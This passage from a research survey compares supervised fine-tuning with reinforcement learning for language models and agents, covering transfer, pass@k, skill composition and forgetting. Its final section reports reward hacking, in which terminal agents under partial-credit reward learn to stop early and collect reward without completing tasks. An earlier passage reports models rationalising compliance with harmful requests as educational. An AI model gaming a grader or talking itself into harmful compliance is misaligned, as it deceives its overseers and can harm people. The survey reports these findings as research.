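Hou and colleagues then restricted the SFT dataset to the roughly 10,000 problems that the model had solved at least once during RL. Training on this smaller dataset transferred better than training on one answer to every problem the teacher could solve, which fits the idea that RL benefits from leaving out problems that are too hard. Next, they included as many correct answers to each problem as RL had found, about 39,600 in all. This raised SFT's average on the 12 benchmarks to slightly below RL's.

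Finally, they matched the total number of answers by adding about 98,600 wrong ones to the SFT data. Trained on all 138,000 answers from the RL-trained model, the SFT model scored 43.7, against 43.8 for RL. Two other models rated samples of the wrong answers, and one judged the intermediate steps correct or mostly correct in 91 per cent of cases, the other in 82 per cent. This may explain why imitating wrong answers did no harm. Replacing about 10,000 of them with new correct answers left the score almost unchanged, at 43.4.

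The number of different answers mattered, so more computation alone does not explain the improvement. When Hou and colleagues trained on the correct answers three times, which took nearly as much computation as one pass through the full dataset, the model transferred less well.

The best mixture, with 90 per cent of the answers from the RL-trained model and 10 per cent from the stronger one, scored 44.4. Hou and colleagues conclude that SFT can generalise better than RL, but their evidence for this is weak. Each average has a standard error of about 0.4 from the choice of test questions, not counting variation between training runs, so a difference of 0.6 could easily be chance. SFT on the best mixture did about as well as RL both here and on a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, where the mixture scored 42.6 and RL 42.5.

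The source of the answers mattered much more. With the same total number of answers, all from the stronger model, SFT scored only 36.7. SFT matched RL only when at least a large part of its data came from a model that RL had already trained. These experiments therefore show that once RL has produced good answers, another copy of the original model can learn from them by imitation, but they don't show that one can skip RL.

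This resembles the tandem experiment on Atari games, except that the passive learner did better here. The passive Atari agents did poorly because they overestimated the value of actions that the active agents rarely took. An SFT model only learns which answers to reproduce, so it has no value estimates to get wrong. The RL-trained model's answers were probably also close to what the original model could already write, which would make them easier to imitate than answers from an unrelated source.

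### Rare solution methods

A larger dataset also contains more ways of solving problems. Hou and colleagues had a language model label the methods in each answer and found 138, including parity arguments, modular arithmetic and dynamic programming. A few were common and many were rare. In a dataset with one answer per problem from the RL-trained model, 101 methods appeared at least 100 times. That number rose to 132 with eight answers per problem and 137 with the answers generated during RL.

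To test whether the rare methods matter, the researchers replaced training answers that used them with answers that used only common methods. On MMLU-Pro, the resulting model used rare methods 455 times instead of 550, and reached a correct answer with them 40 times instead of 108. Training on a method therefore makes a model more likely to use it in another subject. But the experiment does not measure how much of the overall transfer depends on rare methods. The scoring problem on MMLU-Pro may also have distorted the counts of correct answers.

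Their theory explains why SFT could struggle with rare methods. It considers a simplified one-layer transformer and questions with K correct answers, each tied to a clue that may appear in the prompt. Training prompts usually contain many clues, so knowing one method is enough, but each test prompt contains only one clue, so the model needs the method that matches it.

SFT pushes the model towards each method in proportion to how often it appears in the data. A method in half of the examples gets 50 times as strong a push as one in 1 per cent. The RL objective counts every correct answer equally, so the model learns all K methods about equally well. Theorem 4.3 states the result for large K:

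- RL's error on the test prompts shrinks in proportion to 1/K³, whichever methods they need.
- SFT does as well on methods that make up at least 1/log K of its data.
- SFT is right at most half the time on methods that make up no more than 1/K of its data.

With 100 methods, the two limits are about 22 per cent and 1 per cent. At most four methods can each make up 22 per cent of a dataset, so the theorem never guarantees that SFT will master all 100. A larger sample from the same source doesn't change the expected share of each method, only the chance that a rare method appears at all. The theorem is therefore a more direct argument for balancing the data than for collecting more, although Hou and colleagues use it to explain the benefit of scale.

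The theory may also overstate how well RL works in practice. It uses the exact expected reward over all answers and a single large update from a neutral starting point, whereas real RL can reward a method only after sampling it. In the graph experiments of Wang and colleagues, repeated updates on sampled paths gradually reduced the model to one path per problem rather than a balanced set of methods.

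### How long to train, and on what

SFT can also look worse than it is because training stops too soon. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 maths problems with long chains of thought, the written reasoning before an answer. A program had verified every final answer. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at maths but had improved little in other fields and had become worse at following instructions, which is the usual evidence that SFT does not transfer.

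Ren and colleagues kept training for eight passes over the data. On several benchmarks outside maths, performance first fell, then recovered and finally exceeded its starting level. Early in training, the model wrote very long answers and kept returning to unproductive ideas. As performance recovered, its answers became shorter and more accurate. The model seems to have copied the length of the examples before it learned to use the reasoning in them.

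The model scored 59.9 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, after eight passes through 2,500 problems, but 46.8 per cent after one pass through 20,000. Both runs used the same number of updates and the same number of examples per update. Hou and colleagues instead found that new answers helped more than repeated ones. The difficulty of the examples may explain the disagreement, since long reasoning from a much stronger model probably takes more passes to learn than answers close to the trained model's own.

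This also casts doubt on Hou and colleagues' finding of poor transfer from Qwen3-14B's answers. They trained for a single pass, with a learning rate (the size of each update) one fifth of Ren and colleagues', so training might have ended during the early dip. A longer run on the same answers would test this.

The choice of training examples made a large difference, even when all of them were maths or arithmetic problems. The table shows how Qwen3-14B-Base performed after SFT on each of four datasets. NuminaMath is the example of a dataset with low-quality solutions, and Countdown is a simple arithmetic game.

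| SFT data | Hard maths (AIME24) | Programming | Science (GPQA-Diamond) | MMLU-Pro | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 61.8% | 64.2% |
| Maths with long reasoning | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 74.4% | 68.9% |
| The same, reasoning removed | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 69.1% | 71.7% |
| NuminaMath | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 59.0% | 52.8% |
| Countdown with long reasoning | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 65.4% | 61.3% |

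Countdown is similar to the card game of Chu and colleagues, whose SFT data contained no long chains of thought. SFT on long reasoning from Countdown improved performance in programming and science. Removing the reasoning from the maths data took away most of the improvement in these two fields. Long reasoning contains failed attempts, checks and changes of approach, which may be useful in any subject. A model can learn to search from data that includes the search as well as the finished solution, much as Lampinen and colleagues' networks learned to experiment by imitating an experimenter.

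The MMLU-Pro score rose from 61.8 to 74.4 per cent after SFT on maths alone, so maths training does not in itself ruin a model's answers to these questions. This makes a scoring fault a more likely explanation for the scores near 1 per cent in the other study, although the two studies used different base models.

Results also depended on the model's size and prior training. With the same long-reasoning data, the 14-billion-parameter model improved by 19 points on GPQA-Diamond and 18 points in programming, while the smaller Qwen3-8B-Base improved by 9 and 2 points. The weakest models gained little or got worse, even at maths, and tended to write longer answers without reasoning better.

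Long-reasoning SFT improved scores on reasoning tests but also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, because their reasoning sometimes included a justification for complying, such as that the request was educational. All these comparisons are between SFT runs, so they show that SFT can transfer under good conditions, but not how well RL would transfer with the same model, problems and training time.

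### Agents that lose skills elsewhere

The reasoning benchmarks consist mostly of separate questions. Agent tasks are closer to planning, because the agent has to act over many steps and deal with the consequences. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO in one of four text environments and tested it in the other three. In ALFWorld the agent does household tasks, in WebShop it looks for a product that matches a request, and in SciWorld it runs experiments in a simulated laboratory. Sokoban is the box-pushing puzzle, here with a single box and a written list of coordinates.

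The original model almost never succeeded in SciWorld, so Liu and colleagues first trained it with SFT on expert demonstrations from SciWorld, mixed with its own attempts in ALFWorld and WebShop. The table shows success rates before and after RL, averaged over three runs.

| RL environment | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| ALFWorld | 82.5% | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
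| WebShop | 17.0% | 67.0% | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | 49.8% | 13.0% |
| SciWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | 38.2% |

Every agent improved greatly in its own environment and got worse in the other three. Liu and colleagues describe Sokoban as a training environment that generalises well, but the scores of agents trained on it still fell elsewhere, though by less. In SciWorld, the Sokoban agent scored 13.0 per cent and the ALFWorld agent 10.0 per cent, down from 18.0 per cent before RL.

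These results directly test whether planning learned in one environment carries over to another. With twice as much training, the agent's success rate in Sokoban, which requires thinking ahead, rose to around 80 per cent, but it still did worse in the household, shop and laboratory environments than it had before RL. Either the agent did not apply any planning it had learned to those environments, or it lost more there than it gained.

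Chu and colleagues found improvements after RL because their tests were variants of the training task. Liu and colleagues changed the states, possible actions and goals at once. Hou and colleagues also tested other fields, but they started from a model that had not yet learned to answer questions, so almost any training in reasoning could help. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already been trained to answer questions, so its performance could fall further.

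Training in the four RL environments used the same starting model, algorithm and number of updates. But Liu and colleagues did not train an agent with SFT alone on successful attempts from each environment, so their results cannot show whether SFT would have lost more than RL. Published planning benchmarks are also not ideal for comparing SFT with RL, because their reference answers are incomplete, as the CARL study noted, and this puts SFT at a disadvantage.

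The SFT stage before RL reduced forgetting in WebShop, which the SFT data covered, but increased it in Sokoban, which the data did not cover. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a model that had skipped SFT and had only had a short period of RL in WebShop. When this model trained on Sokoban, its success rate in WebShop fell from 34.4 to 15.0 per cent, whereas that of the model with SFT fell only from 38.3 to 34.0. After RL in WebShop, the model without SFT kept its Sokoban score, at 12.8 per cent compared with 12.5 before, while the score of the model with SFT fell from 14.1 to 9.0.

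Written reasoning also affected transfer. With the SFT model, an agent trained in ALFWorld with written reasoning succeeded in WebShop 30.5 per cent of the time, compared with 1.0 per cent for one trained without it. Among the models without the SFT stage, the agent trained without written reasoning did slightly better in ALFWorld itself, at 77.0 per cent against 73.0, so testing only in the training environment would have made the less adaptable agent look better. However, agents trained in WebShop without written reasoning did better in Sokoban than those trained with it.

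Liu and colleagues looked for properties of an environment that reduce the losses. The two best training environments, SciWorld and Sokoban, had long descriptions of the current situation and required many steps. With only four environments, this could easily be a coincidence, and they call the evidence indicative rather than conclusive. They then tested one of the properties directly by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to the descriptions in half of the training attempts. For the agent trained in WebShop after SFT, success in ALFWorld rose from 17.0 to 25.8 per cent, which is above its level before RL, and the scores in Sokoban and SciWorld rose by about two or three points. The reward and the algorithm stayed the same, so the improvement came from slightly more variety in what the agent saw. But without the SFT stage, the same change made the ALFWorld agent better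 in WebShop and worse in Sokoban.

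## Language models: whether reinforcement learning adds strategies or selects existing ones

Policy gradient methods can only reinforce answers that the model produces. If a language model sometimes finds a correct solution, RL may just make that solution more frequent. Researchers disagree about whether RL also leads to solutions that the original model could not have found, and the answer depends partly on how they measure what a model can do.

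### Counting rare successes

The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. A model that solves a problem in 2 per cent of attempts fails 100 times in a row with a probability of 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.13, so its pass@100 is about 87 per cent. To estimate pass@k, researchers collect n attempts, count the c correct ones and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

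where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of selections without a correct attempt. With one correct answer in four attempts, three of the six possible pairs lack it, so pass@2 is 0.5.

RL can raise a model's pass@1 and lower its pass@100. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2 per cent of the time. After RL, it solves the first problem 90 per cent of the time and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 rises from 2 to 45 per cent, but its average pass@100 falls from 87 to 50 per cent.

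Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in maths, programming and problems with images. The RL-trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them when the number of attempts, k, reached the tens or hundreds. The table shows results from one GRPO training run on 2,000 difficult maths problems, both on those problems and on 821 new ones.

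| RL updates | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the improvement in pass@1 on new problems came in the first 150 updates, which lowered pass@256 by less than a point. Over the next 300 updates, pass@1 rose by 16.4 points on the training problems but only 3.2 on new ones, while pass@256 on new problems fell by 4.4. Much of the drop in pass@256 therefore happened while the model was overfitting its training problems. Yue and colleagues also compared six RL algorithms on the new problems. Three finished slightly above the base model's pass@256 and three slightly below, so RL does not always lower pass@256, but none of the six clearly raised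 it.

Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k. Answers in the AIME maths competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind rare successes. They looked at 25 school-level problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. Guessing is even less likely to explain the results in programming, where an answer must pass a set of tests.

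They also argue that the base model could have written the RL-trained model's answers itself. Their evidence is perplexity, which is e raised to the power of a model's average cross-entropy loss per token, and is lower for text the model considers more probable. Under the base model, the RL-trained model's answers had about the same perplexity as the base model's own more typical answers. This is weak evidence, because it covers only two problems and perplexity averages over the whole answer. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, lowering one token's probability from 0.8 to 0.0001 raises the perplexity by less than 1 per cent, so a rare but decisive idea could easily go undetected.

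### Selecting answers without training

If RL mainly selects among existing answers, better sampling from the base model should achieve some of the same improvement. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) tests this with a power distribution, which raises the probability of every answer to a fixed power and rescales the results to sum to 1. For example, a power of four changes probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent to about 87, 11 and 2 per cent. The method approximates this distribution by repeatedly rewriting parts of an answer. Without any training or reward, it nearly matched GRPO's single-attempt performance on tasks like those in GRPO's training, and sometimes did better on other tasks.

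*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school maths problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. A problem counted as wrong if the model's most probable answer was wrong. When the researchers sampled 64 answers to each problem from the original model, it solved all 29 at least once, and it was right in 23.5 per cent of single attempts. The problems were therefore not far beyond the model's ability before RL.

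### Learning to combine skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tried to teach a model something it could not already do. They first taught it individual functions that change a string of letters. One function might reverse a word and another might double its last letter, so applying both to "cat" gives "tac" and then "tacc". RL on two-function problems then taught the model to solve combinations it had not seen, including combinations of more than two functions. The ability also carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's individual skills. Next-token training on the same data had none of these effects.

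Yuan and colleagues think the pass@k findings hold only for tasks that the base model already does well on when given many attempts. On MATH500, one of Yue and colleagues' benchmarks, the base model reached 96.2 per cent with 256 attempts, which left almost no room for improvement. The objection is less convincing for the harder problems in the table, because the base model failed to solve almost a third of them even with 256 attempts.

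For RL to teach a model to combine skills, the practice problems have to require combining them. When Yuan and colleagues applied RL only to single functions, the model became good at those but could not combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) similarly found that RL on separate maths skills greatly improved each skill but did not reliably help with problems that needed two of them. On problems that required a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

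*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of practice directly. One model practised single operations on data structures, such as inserting a number into a list, and another practised sequences of operations. For example, the second model might be given the list 1, 2, 3 and have to insert 4 at position 2, delete the number at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1. Counting positions from zero, the result is 2, 5, 4, 3. Both models trained with the same algorithm for the same number of updates.

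Training on sequences of operations improved performance on both sequences and single operations, but training on single operations did little for sequences. One reason is that errors accumulate over a sequence, as they do in imitation learning. Sequences also lead to intermediate states that single-operation practice may never include. When the task required splitting the work into branches and merging the results, the performance of the model trained on single operations soon fell to almost zero as problems grew, even though it handled the individual steps nearly perfectly.

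He and colleagues also trained a model with SFT on worked solutions written by a program. It did well on problems of the lengths it had trained on but much worse on longer ones, and RL generalised better to the longer ones. The SFT solutions all followed fixed templates, so part of RL's advantage may come from more varied solutions.

Combination training also works with ordinary maths. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which the second required the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a four-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 69.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 40.3 per cent after RL on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78.4 and 58.5 per cent.

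*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that some combinations of steps remain difficult after RL training. It studied the arithmetic game Countdown, where (8 − 2) × (7 − 3) and 2 × (3 × (9 − 5)) both make 24. The first expression is balanced, with one subtraction on each side of the multiplication, while the second nests each step inside the right-hand side of the one before. RL-trained models could solve larger problems than they had practised and use unfamiliar arrangements of steps, but they learned the balanced kind first and remained unreliable at the nested kind. An overall pass@k score does not show this weakness.

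### Choosing a method and improving it

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) separates selection from improvement using arithmetic that wraps around after 10, like hours on a clock. The experiment replaced the numbers with arbitrary symbols so that remembered answers would be useless. Some problems gave a starting number and a list of operations, which suits a method that works forwards from the start. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number, which suits a method that undoes the operations from the end.

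After supervised fine-tuning on problems of two to five steps, a model trained only on forward solutions solved almost all problems of the first kind and 60 to 65 per cent of the second kind. A model trained only on backward solutions showed the reverse. A third model, trained on both, picked a direction at random, so all three scored about 80 per cent overall.

The models' performance then diverged during RL on problems of six to nine steps. The forward model levelled off at about 60 per cent and the backward model at about 50, because neither improved on the kind of problem its method did not suit. The model with both methods learned which one to use and reached at least 95 per cent on both kinds. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new method appear. RL did make the existing methods more reliable, but only when its problems were harder than those in SFT.

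They consider better chaining of steps an improvement to an existing strategy, whereas Yuan and colleagues call it a new skill, so much of the dispute is about what counts as new. In both studies, RL extended what a model could do with steps it could already perform, and neither study shows RL adding a basic step that the model lacked.

It is hard to teach a model skills it lacks through RL because GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails. If a model solves a problem once in 256 attempts, about 97 per cent of groups of eight answers contain no correct one. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) addressed this with a stronger model's solutions in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. In each of three rounds, they chose 20 problems that their own model rarely or never solved, trained it on the stronger model's solutions with SFT and then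 continued with RL.

This raised pass@256 on three maths benchmarks by an average of 9.8 points across five models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. A model can therefore go beyond its original range, but here the teacher supplied the crucial examples. Similarly, Yue and colleagues found that a model trained by SFT on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, beat its base model at every k. In these cases, passive learning added strategies that RL alone had not found.

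Longer RL may also help models learn new strategies. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that prolonged training on many kinds of task improved a 1.5-billion-parameter model by 14.7 per cent in maths and 54.8 per cent in logic puzzles. Selecting existing strategies could also raise scores, so these gains do not show that RL added new ones. However, Cai and colleagues also cite work in which long, carefully controlled RL extended the range of problems a model could solve.

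### What pretraining has already supplied

Yue and colleagues suggest that pretraining both makes RL on language models possible and limits it. There are so many possible texts that an untrained model would almost never write a correct solution, so it would have nothing to learn from. A pretrained model writes sensible answers from the start, but its attempts stay close to what it has already learned. Those that stray further usually fail, and RL then makes them less likely.

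The pretraining text also contains many examples of human planning, such as worked solutions, travel plans and accounts of people who reached a dead end and tried something else. If a model starts to check its work or change its approach during RL, comparing it with the base model shows that training made the behaviour more common, but not whether reward could have produced it without those examples.

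Invented tasks solve only part of this problem. The arbitrary symbols in *Select and Improve* rule out remembered answers, but the model had probably read many examples of people solving equations by undoing operations. Even so, the model trained only on forward solutions did not start working backwards when that would have earned more reward. SFT may have made the method too rare for RL to find, so having seen a strategy does not guarantee that a model can use it during RL.

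Networks with no pretraining give clearer evidence about where planning comes from. The Sokoban agents of Guez and colleagues learned to plan from reward, without human examples. But they had four possible moves and a memory laid out like the board, so their success does not show that reward could teach an untrained language model to plan.

### Abilities that SFT removes and RL restores

RL can also appear to add an ability when it restores one that earlier training suppressed. In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) followed two models through SFT and then RL on the card game of Chu and colleagues, where the picture cards have different values in the test than in training. The table shows accuracy under the test rule.

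| Model | Best point during SFT | End of SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 11 billion parameters | 17.5% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 19.7% | 17.1% | 19.7% |

Accuracy under the training rule kept rising throughout SFT, so a test on familiar problems would not have shown the lost ability. RL recovered three quarters of what the Llama model had lost and all of what the Qwen model had. As in Chu and colleagues' experiments, RL could no longer restore the ability when SFT had gone on too long.

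The percentages match a test of 234 problems, which would mean that the Qwen model lost only six problems and then regained them. Jin and colleagues also picked the best point during SFT by its score on the changed rule, so the best score probably includes some luck. The Llama result is more convincing because that model lost 20 problems and then regained 15. The preprint still contains editing notes.

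To find out what had changed inside the models, Jin and colleagues split each weight matrix W into

W = UΣVᵀ.

The columns of U and V are directions in the network's activity, and the numbers in Σ set how strongly the matrix amplifies each direction. Both SFT and RL left the amplification almost unchanged but rotated the directions. Restoring the fifth of the directions with the largest amplification, or those in the first quarter of the layers, brought back 70 to 80 per cent of the performance under the changed rule. But SFT and RL rotated the directions by similar amounts, so the size of the rotation cannot explain why SFT removed the ability to work under the changed rule and RL restored it.

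RL may disturb existing abilities less because it trains on the model's own answers. When training raises the probability of a token, the gradient on that token's logit is proportional to 1 − q, where q is its current probability. This factor is 0.99 for a token in someone else's answer with a probability of 0.01, but only 0.1 for a token that the model already gives a probability of 0.9. The model's own answers consist mostly of such high-probability tokens. RL can still cause some forgetting. In experiments by Liu, Guan and colleagues, RL in one environment made agents worse in the other three.

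### Old skills in new combinations

Agents that type commands into a computer allow a more detailed look at what RL changes. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model with SFT and then RL. Another language model marked which of 60 skills, such as searching files or installing software, the agent used in each of 589 test tasks.

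Yao and colleagues found that skills an agent often used together before RL still tended to occur together afterwards, with a correlation of 0.83 between the two patterns. RL had a larger effect on which tasks the agent solved with similar sets of skills, where the correlation was only 0.27. They conclude that RL kept the agent's skills and changed when it used them.

The second correlation is less reliable than the first, though, because each task's pattern consists of only 60 yes-or-no marks from one attempt, while each skill's pattern covers 589 tasks. Chance differences between attempts would lower the second correlation more, even if RL had changed nothing. Comparing two sets of attempts by the same SFT model would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

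A second analysis supports the conclusion more directly. Yao and colleagues tried to predict which tasks the agent had solved, using either the skills in its attempts or 12 features of its behaviour, such as whether it repeated itself or checked its work before finishing. They measured the chance that a solved task received a higher score than an unsolved one. This was about 0.55 for predictions based on skills, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. For predictions based on behaviour, it was 0.64 before RL and 0.74 after.

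The changes also carried over to other subjects. After RL on about 800 debugging and system administration tasks, the agent solved 49.2 per cent of held-out tasks covering eight subjects, up from 32.3 per cent. Its success rate in data processing, which it had not practised during RL, rose from 29.2 to 47.7 per cent. Transfer was probably easier here than for the agents of Liu and colleagues, because all these tasks used the same command line, while those agents had to switch to environments with different actions.

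### Learning what the grader rewards

RL reinforces whatever raises the score, including behaviour that has little to do with the task, such as how an answer is formatted. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* attributes most of the early improvement in its experiments to the model learning to put answers inside the required tags. Over another 2,000 updates, accuracy under lenient scoring also rose, from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent, so the model eventually got better at the problems themselves.

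Yao and colleagues saw a more harmful effect when they gave partial credit. Half of the reward was the share of tests that the agent's work passed, and the other half was a bonus for passing all of them. Suppose an agent has passed eight of ten tests and can stop with a reward of 0.4. If continuing has a 30 per cent chance of passing every test but otherwise leaves the work passing none, its expected reward is only 0.3, so the agent does better by stopping. If only complete success were rewarded, stopping would earn nothing.

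Agents that started from SFT on a narrow range of skills learned to stop too soon. Their scores kept rising on tasks like those in training but fell on separate benchmarks, a sign of reward hacking (earning reward without doing what the designers intended). Some of the automatic tests were also faulty. Agents that started from more varied SFT data improved on the benchmarks under the same partial reward, perhaps because they had the skills to finish the tasks properly. However, the varied dataset was almost six times as large, so its size may also explain the improvement. In another experiment with better tests, a varied dataset of the same size as the narrow one gave similar results after SFT but clearly better results after RL.

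Better graders also helped. Yao and colleagues found at least one fault in more than 60 per cent of the tasks in a public training collection, such as tests that were too weak or did not match the instructions. They kept fewer than 30 per cent of the tasks, and RL on this smaller set produced larger average gains on both benchmarks they used for the comparison.

They also tried rewarding good working habits directly. Successful agents tended to check their work before finishing and to avoid repeating themselves. Penalizing repetition improved the agent's results. Rewarding the agent for checking its work made it check more often but did not help it solve more tasks.
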